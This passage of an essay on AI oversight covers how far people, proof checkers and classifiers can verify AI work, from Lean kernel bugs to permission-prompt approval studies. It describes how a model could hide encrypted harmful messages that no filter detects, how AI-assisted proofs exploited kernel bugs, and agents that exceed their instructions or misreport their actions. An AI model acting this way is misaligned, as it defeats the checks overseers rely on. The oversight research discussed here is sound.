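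In these cases the client knew what she wanted and the result was visible, or a reliable test existed. Leike's counterexample is nutritional supplements. Buyers can't measure what is in them without laboratory equipment, and the market is full of products that lack their advertised benefits or contain contaminants. The problem gets worse if somebody optimises the product for the buyer's approval. A commenter on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that selecting research that looks promising to a human reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. The dispute over expertise is therefore largely about how much alignment work resembles the moon landing and how much resembles supplements.

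### Which work people can judge

Leike lists exceptions to his principle. It is easier to sign one's name than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted dog picture. He leaves open whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it when the reviewer can't run it, perhaps because she suspects it contains something malicious. He suggests that rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Much of the ease of checking seems to come from being able to try things out.

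The distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which Leike discussed in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in 2024, captures part of this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* treats it as a spectrum, with tasks like proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment at the crisp end and tasks like deciding what a research paper implies at the fuzzy end.

But some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Hardly anyone could state exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, yet almost everyone can recognise one. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard to supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Crisp tasks can also be hard to check, as Kempe's proof shows, and they tend to contain fuzzy ones. An AI agent that tests another model for bad behaviour produces results that look crisp, but it has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build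 the test and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Most physicists accepted it without good evidence and dropped it only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Individual judgement failed, but physics recovered because people could test the idea and try again. This kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it may not work at all for AI that could do catastrophic harm, because developers might release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake.

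Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to judge is what he calls "number go up" research, where people only check whether some measure improved. Some alignment work is like this, such as reducing how often a model cheats on its tests. Normal science is the next easiest. Researchers have to interpret experiments and decide which ones are worth running. These judgements are fuzzier, but new predictions and mathematical arguments help to correct them, and Carlsmith considers the human record here fairly strong. He puts much of alignment research in this group.

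The remaining category is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements are hard to resolve. In alignment, the category includes theories about agency and descriptions of threats that nobody can yet test for. Conceptual questions can become empirical. Researchers once discussed deceptive AI almost entirely in the abstract, but they can now run experiments on some of the same ideas. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do a great deal of empirical research first, and that this will improve how people evaluate conceptual research.

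His distinction explains much of the disagreement. Christiano's claim about research and development is most convincing for normal science, where a bad idea eventually fails a test. Wentworth and Yudkowsky are mostly worried about properties that nobody can safely test in advance. Both sides could be right about their own cases. If so, the proportion of each kind of work matters more than any general rule about whether checking is easier than doing.

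Experience with current systems may make checking look easier, compared with doing, than it really is. *benchmarking real work* (2026) points out that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, favour tasks that a computer can grade, which are also the tasks developers can most easily train models on. The essay adds, on anecdotal evidence, that models seem to do worse on work that people grade by hand. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports that Anthropic's Claude now writes almost all the research code, but he thinks fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste might end up slowing the work.

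Leike also argues that if people can't evaluate alignment research, they are in trouble with or without AI, because a human who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else that it was right. This argument applies even to conceptual research, and it is a strong reason not to treat human judgement as worthless. But it doesn't show that people can judge an AI's research as well as a colleague's, because they rarely judge a colleague's work by the output alone.

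Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can get AI systems to do alignment research safely, and as well as the best human experts, without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. Someone would still have to decide that those systems were safe enough to use. That takes a safety case, an argument that combines test results, experiments and assumptions into an overall estimate of the risk. Carlsmith thinks making this case is at least partly conceptual work, so the highest-stakes approval would depend on the kind of judgement that people have the weakest record of getting right.

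## What a passed check guarantees

People accept a safety case based on judgement that nobody can fully test in advance. At the other extreme, a computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, so it hardly matters who wrote the proof or why. Most checks on an AI's work guarantee less than a proof check does, and how much less depends on what the reviewer can assume about the outputs she didn't see and the system that produced them.

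### Proofs that a machine checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written as computer code. Lean, which dates from 2013, is the one mathematicians have adopted most widely, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Hales describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

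A Lean user writes a statement and then a proof of it. A part of Lean called the elaborator expands the proof into detailed steps that each apply a basic rule. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks each step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. Only the kernel has to be right, because anything a careless author or faulty elaborator produces still has to pass it.

Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,051, whether they were found through insight, luck or theft. A formal proof is a certificate in the same sense, so the check is just as strict when the author is cleverer or less honest.

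On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, a smaller, nonzero part of the space, into itself. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like ordinary space, but it can have infinitely many dimensions. An operator is a rule that moves the points of the space in a regular way. An internal Claude model built an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no.

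In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, the website Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt the proof from its 3,753 lines of source files and ran it through three separately written kernels, all of which accepted it. The audit also listed the axioms, which a proof may assume without proving. This matters because a dishonest author could simply assume the theorem. The proof relied on 55,855 definitions, theorems and other components, which used only Lean's three standard axioms.

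In 2023, two preprints claimed the opposite result. Each must contain a mistake, even if nobody ever finds it. We can conclude this without comparing the mathematicians' reputations with the model's.

### Whether the statement says what people meant

The kernel establishes that a proof proves its statement, but somebody still has to read the statement to check that it means what people intended. In the invariant subspace problem, the subspace must be "closed", which means roughly that it includes its own limits. Without that word, the question is much easier and has the opposite answer. One can apply the operator repeatedly to any nonzero point and combine the results. These combinations form a subspace that the operator maps into itself, and they never fill the whole space. When Go Check Yourself deleted "closed" from the formal statement, the proof failed, as it should.

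Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a simpler example. It presents two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false.

That mistake would come to light quickly because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the independent researcher Miltiadis Karazoupis (2026) planted one in a Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so $3 + 3 - 20$ is 0. Karazoupis used this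 subtraction where the conjecture requires exact equality, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks accepted the proof. He then tested 999,998 even numbers, and the solution was correct only for 6.

A reviewer could have caught this by trying the statement on the number 20. Such errors are harder to catch when the statement is long. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The definitions behind the formal statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the hardest definitions. The post argues that Axiom's system managing to prove the statement is by far the best evidence that the statement is right.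 This is reasonable, since a random slip in a definition would probably have made the theorem false, as in the Fermat example. The proof is less reassuring if the system that wrote the definitions also stood to gain from an easier theorem.

Sometimes the code doesn't cover a paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 results with code, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who knows only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

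A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They also show that in general, translating ordinary mathematical language faithfully is harder than deciding whether programs halt, because somebody has to resolve the ambiguities. If the formal statement is right, such a mismatch doesn't threaten the theorem, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one. But a reader who studies the written argument is relying on something that no kernel checked.

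The best remedy is to have people agree on the statement to be proved before the AI starts work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents wrote a formal proof in a little under two weeks. Nobody had to read its 13 million lines to know what they proved, because a separate tool confirmed that the theorem matched the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check.

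Most work has no such library to draw on. Suppose the developer with the billing software wants a proof that the agent's new invoice storage is correct. She could write a specification, an exact statement of the property the output should have: every old invoice appears exactly once in the new format, with the same total. A proof would cover every possible invoice, including kinds nobody thought to test, but it would guarantee nothing about due dates, because she didn't include them in the specification. She couldn't write a specification for the report on why customers abandon a payment, because nobody can state exactly what would make its recommendation good.

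### When the checker has a fault

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but only because of a bug in its kernel. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), recounts that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and that the developers posted a fix an hour after his report. Version 4.32.2 came out the same day. According to the release note (Lean, 2026), the bug could have been used to "prove" any theorem.

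The guarantee is only as good as the kernel, so the author's honesty matters again when the kernel has a fault. An ordinary proof would not have triggered this fault, because the elaborator catches the kind of error involved. Only someone who bypassed the elaborator could exploit it. Lean's developers could have prevented that bypass, but de Moura rejects the idea because a kernel that relies on other software to filter out bad proofs no longer protects anyone from a dishonest author.

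A second kernel normally helps, as a second reviewer does, if the two make independent errors. But a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, also accepted the Collatz disproof, through an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. Even if two kernels make independent errors on honest authors' proofs, their errors may not be independent when someone is looking for a proof that exploits bugs in both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

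AI systems have become good at finding such faults. According to the notes for version 4.32.1 from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin had found an earlier kernel bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September, adversarial testing with AI had turned up three more. Lean also documents another case in which nanoda again accepted the bogus proof. The developers fixed all of these faults, and each fix makes the kernel less likely to accept a false proof.

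They have also added more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduces one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under heavy human supervision. The proof relies on the official kernel and assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent. It also doesn't cover bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so the developers made a second version in another programming language. People still have to trust something, but a forger would now have to get a false proof past several quite different programs.

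*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that everyone who reviewed the Collatz disproof, Claude included, found the cheat. It also describes a wager that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. Even if that happens, a formal proof will remain much stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion. But Lean's acceptance doesn't make a proof certain to be correct when a capable system has had every chance to search for a way around Lean.

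### What a clean sample shows

Few outputs come with a proof. The developer can't prove that the agent's commands are all harmless, but she can check some of them and draw a conclusion about the rest. Suppose she picks outputs at random and finds nothing wrong with any of them. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are bad, and assume for now that she recognises every bad one she sees. A single check then comes back clean with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent checks all come back clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were high, a long clean run would be very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any $p$ that gives such a run less than a 5% chance, so the limit is where

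$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the developer can put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence after 300 clean checks. This means that if the rate were higher, she would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean results. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

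Reviewers miss things, however. With a catch rate of $c$, a check turns up a problem only if the output is bad and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability $pc$. Replacing $p$ with $pc$ in the derivation gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{nc}.$$

If the developer catches half of the bad outputs she looks at, 300 clean checks let her conclude that the failure rate is below 2%, rather than below 1%. The table shows how many clean checks she would need for stricter limits.

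| Failure rate to rule out | Catches all bad outputs | Catches half | Catches a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 6 million | 30 million |

Sampling is therefore practical for ordinary mistakes but close to useless for rare disasters. An agent that issues 10,000 commands a month at a failure rate just under 1% could issue almost 100 bad ones. That may be tolerable if each takes ten minutes to repair, but not if one could delete the customer database.

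The rule also assumes that the unchecked outputs resemble the checked ones. Random selection ensures this within a fixed batch, but not for next month's outputs, which may involve different tasks or a new version of the model. A system that behaves differently when it is being checked also breaks the assumption. Developers often check whatever seems suspicious instead of sampling at random. They probably find more problems that way, but they lose the guarantee, because nobody knows how the outputs that seemed fine compare with the ones they checked.

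The catch rate $c$ is an average over different kinds of error. A reviewer might catch 90% of wrong totals and none of the security holes. In that case $c$ is 0 for security holes, and the checks can't show that security holes are rare, however many outputs pass.

### Certifying a claim by asking questions

A reviewer can question the system that made an output as well as inspect the output itself. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when her questions justify accepting a claim that she couldn't have established herself. They build on interactive proofs, an idea from the 1980s in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier.

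The running example is a conference schedule. A model claims that its schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser lists everything that must be true for the claim to hold, such as that Lee's panel and keynote don't overlap. She draws an item at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the panel starts fifteen minutes before the keynote ends, nothing the model says can make the check of that item pass.

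For a series of such checks to certify a claim, several conditions have to hold:

- The claim is definitely true or false, and neither it nor the records change during the review.
- Each check that counts has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers.
- The person carries out each check correctly with at least some known probability, again whatever the model answers.
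- She decides beforehand how much evidence is enough, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and also rejects it if she runs out of time.

Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes one correctly executed check, and $c$ the lowest chance that the person executes it correctly. A false claim then gets through one round with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

She starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by $1/\bar q$ after every pass. If she accepts only once the score reaches $1/\delta$, her chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most $\delta$, however the model adapts its answers. To keep the risk at or below 5%, she needs a score of 20. Zhang and colleagues prove this without assuming that the rounds are independent or that the model is honest.

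How useful this is depends mostly on $q$. If the schedule has 200 requirements and only one fails, a random draw has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. By the rule of three, the organiser needs about 600 clean draws, three times the work of checking the whole list once. Sampling makes sense here only if she has many conflicts to find or can tolerate a few.

Checking the product of two large matrices, or tables of numbers, is a much better case. The reviewer can do it without repeating the multiplication. She picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the two original matrices in turn, multiplies it separately by the claimed product, and compares the results. If the product is wrong anywhere, the results differ at least half the time. Each pass doubles her score, so after five passes it is 32. The method works because one small test involves every entry in the product, and no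 test of this kind is known for a business report.

Reviewer mistakes can sharply increase the risk of rejecting good work. Suppose the reviewer carries out only 80% of these checks correctly. She then needs six passes instead of five, and a mistake on any of them can make a correct answer look wrong. Her chance of completing six checks without a mistake is only $0.8^6$, or 26%. The method therefore can't guarantee that she will accept good work more than 26% of the time, even if the model answers every question perfectly.

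Zhang and colleagues compare five quick matrix checks with one full recalculation that takes the same total effort. Under their assumptions, a person makes a mistake in the full recalculation about 6% of the time, so the risk of accepting a wrong product could exceed 5%. The five quick checks reduce that risk to about 3%, but may reject up to 9% of correct products. This advantage depends on assumed figures for mental load. When they halve the figure for the full recalculation, it also meets both of their targets.

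On this account, asking a model to explain itself doesn't count as a check. The developer could ask the agent ten follow-up questions about its customer study, find every answer convincing, and still have no certified evidence, because the agent might have answered just as convincingly if its report were false. She can still use the answers to decide where to look, even for most of her checks, as long as she chooses some checks at random and bases her guarantee only on those.

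The third condition is probably the hardest to meet. It requires the person checking to be reliable even when the model words its answers to confuse her. Nobody can prove that about a person, and the paper's simulations used a second language model in place of a human.

### Harm that a filter can't detect

A person who reads outputs is a kind of outside filter who sees the request and the response but not the model's internal workings. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no such filter can catch every harmful output from every possible model.

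The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In one such puzzle, the solver has to find the result of squaring a number a million times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ at each step. Cryptographers assume that she has to do the squarings one after another unless she knows the factors of $n$. The puzzle's maker knows them because he built $n$ by multiplying two primes, such as 83 and 97 to get 8,051. He can use them to get the answer in a few dozen multiplications. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long.

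A language model uses random numbers to help choose its words. In the construction, a malicious model replaces those numbers with a harmful message, encrypted and locked in a puzzle. Good encryption looks random, so the text reads just as it would have otherwise. But someone who works back from the words to the numbers and then solves the puzzle can recover the message.

More exactly, the theorem is that for every model there is a second model, about equally fast, and a measure of harm. The second model's outputs are harmful by that measure, and no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. "Efficient" again means polynomial time, and the result holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. A related theorem about filters on requests is that a malicious user can disguise a harmful request so that no filter much faster than the model can tell it from an innocent one.

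Both theorems need time-lock puzzles to exist, and several results from late 2026 bear on whether they do. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the schemes, so until they publish more, outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses make it easier to factor large numbers. If they do, the squaring puzzle is less secure, because anyone who can factor $n$ can take the shortcut.

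Other puzzles rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, covers Anthropic's work on these problems. Anthropic found a new quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure, but no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and its other findings strengthened the case for lattices without that structure. So it still looks reasonable to assume that some time-lock puzzle exists, whether or not the squaring puzzle turns out to be affected. If every known puzzle were broken, the theorems would lose their support, but that wouldn't show that a good filter exists.

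The theorem about outputs is much less alarming for everyday oversight than its wording suggests. It proves that an undetectable model and a matching kind of harm exist, but not that any real model behaves this way. The harm comes from a message that something in the outside world has to decode, whereas a command that deletes a colleague's branches does visible damage. Ball and colleagues themselves point out that filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge.

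Their harder case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. Such a plan could well get past a reviewer. But the theorem doesn't show that spotting the discrimination is as hard as breaking a code, and a reviewer who knows the clients might see it at once. The theorem also doesn't show what share of ordinary harmful outputs a filter misses.

Ball and colleagues respond to the charge of artificiality by saying that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network through a flaw that people had considered only theoretical. Such cases are a good reason not to rely on output checks alone against a capable system that might be hostile. For the branches, the invoices and the customer study, the guarantee depends on how many of the bad outputs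 in front of her the reviewer notices, and no theorem supplies that number.

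## How well people check when there is much to check

In a study of permission prompts published in August 2026, Anthropic tried to measure how often people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with a coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew the session was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

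Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which judges actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
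| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. So they helped least with the commands that the classifier missed, probably because commands that the classifier treats as harmless also tend to look harmless to testers.

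The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving prompts quickly from the start. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so tiredness from a long session can't explain most of the misses.

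Anthropic sells the product it was testing. Simon Willison, a programmer who accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe, wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, though people who know they are in an evaluation may also be more careful than usual. Anthropic reports a catch rate but should also have reported how often the testers refused harmless commands.

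The company still advises people to personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. In its earlier account of auto mode, it reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Human reviewers can catch what the classifier misses only if they are much more careful than the testers were.

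### What an everyday approval tells us

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most commands are harmless and an excellent reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The testers' results make the figure more worrying. If nearly all real commands are harmless, 97% is close to the approval rate for harmless ones, while the testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much an approval raises the odds that an output is good, is then roughly

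$$L \approx \frac{0.97}{0.864} \approx 1.12.$$

Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. The odds that a given command is harmless are 999 to 1 before anyone checks it and about 1,120 to 1 after someone approves it, an increase of about 12%. With the 5% catch rate from late in a session, the increase is about 2%. This is only an illustration, since the two approval rates come from different groups of people, but it suggests that an approval barely changes the odds.

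Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Plans may need changes more often than commands do, but a plan also comes in ordinary language, at a natural pause, and describes something the user cares about. Most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies this as the case where people get the least information.

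Many users avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set a standing rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action; some reports fell into both groups. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code that script contains.

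Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

### Habit and deference

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. After a run of harmless requests, people learn to expect that the answer is always yes, and reading each request interrupts their work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because people may be approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

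Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people check carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. But developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review, including destructive commands.

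Automation bias is a separate problem, in which even an alert person may accept a machine's suggestion when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that people who rely on a fallible aid tend to overlook a problem when the aid gives no warning, and to act on its advice even when that advice is wrong. Even experts make these mistakes, and training and instructions haven't prevented them.

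Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed something similar with an agent that uses a web browser. In the first of three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, one participant asked the agent to order food. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, although the browser showed only two. In another task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, in six attempts, was that the agent failed to find the youth price and used an estimate instead. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

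### Why rare errors get through

People notice a much larger share of bad requests when they see them often. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw only a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. This is surprising because the danger was often less obvious. In one example, the agent made a seemingly harmless request to send a file to an approved auditor, but it had built the file from data the user had said must not leave the company.

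Rarity is probably part of the explanation, but the testers were also busy with a coding task, while the volunteers had nothing else to do. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied rarity on its own by having people search for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. Reducing the share of searches with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. This matters for breast cancer screening because only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have the disease, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

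Some of the extra misses come from a strategy that makes sense if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose a reviewer gets an impression of how suspicious each output is and rejects those above some threshold. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are bad and $d'$ her ability to tell good from bad. In the standard model, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes overall, and the catch rate $H$ that results, are

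$$x^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad H = \Phi(d' - x^*),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With a $d'$ of 2, she should catch 84% of bad outputs when half of all outputs are bad. When only 1% are bad, the same reviewer should catch just 10%, because a lower threshold would make her reject too many good outputs. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, however, the two effects cancel out. She should then go back to the lower threshold and catch 84%, at the price of rejecting 16% of the good outputs. Few developers would put up with that many interruptions, even if the arithmetic favours it.

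Attention also affects how well people check. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. After a quarter of the searches, they were asked whether they had been thinking about the task. People shown a T in only 10% of searches missed it more often than those shown one in half of them, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. The result depends on people reporting their thoughts honestly, and a letter on a screen is much simpler than a shell command. But it is still consistent with developers missing problems because they are thinking about the next task when a prompt appears.

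The low-prevalence effect is hard to eliminate. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review earlier attempts. Making people wait before they answered didn't eliminate the effect, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. An approval button that stays grey for five seconds may therefore do little to help people catch rare errors.

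### Clearer prompts and displays

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study saw one of four displays. The first was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command, and the third added the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth presented the same facts as the log but connected them, for instance by stating that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice data and was about to send it to the auditor.

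| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| With the consequences stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information clearly helped here, raising the likelihood ratio of an approval from about 1.7 with the conventional prompt to about 3.6 with the consequences stated. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from connecting those facts might be due to chance, since the interval for the estimated difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. The best display also took people twice as long, or 55 minutes a day instead of 27 for someone who answers 100 prompts. Nobody knows whether people would keep reading so carefully once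 unsafe requests became rare.

More information can also make people more confident without making them better at finding errors. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of what the agent had done. Participants recognised only 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, against 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but participants' explanations are consistent with this difference. Several said they accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it seemed reasonable.

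The researchers then built a new display around the requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence, and tested it against the original on 12 new participants. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With so few people, the real effect on accuracy could be larger or smaller. Still, a column of green ticks may reassure people more than it helps them check, particularly as the ticks were based on the agent's own account of which requirements it had met.

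### Asking people less often

If reviewers' attention is limited, an agent could save it for the decisions that matter by sending fewer actions for review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this approach. An AI model scores 125 agent actions for risk, and a simulated reviewer checks those above a chosen threshold. She is perfect at first, but after a certain number of reviews, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further one, until she catches only 20% of the dangerous actions she sees.

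With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending the reviewer every action lets 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions lets 42% through, even though some dangerous ones then run without review. With a capacity of 50, the best share to escalate is 72%, which cuts the dangerous actions let through from 39% to 22%. An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. When the simulated guard escalated most routine actions, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones was approved 40% of the time. When the guard escalated about a quarter of them, the same attack failed.

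The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so it isn't evidence that they do. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer misses nothing, but Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions. If fresh reviewers typically miss that many, sending them fewer prompts would raise their catch rate from 5% to 17% at best. The gain could be larger if the testers had formed habits over months of clicking through prompts at work, since those habits might fade once prompts became rare and usually important.

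One experiment gives little support so far to the idea that people judge an assistant's actions better when they don't also have to approve the harmless ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself and left the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

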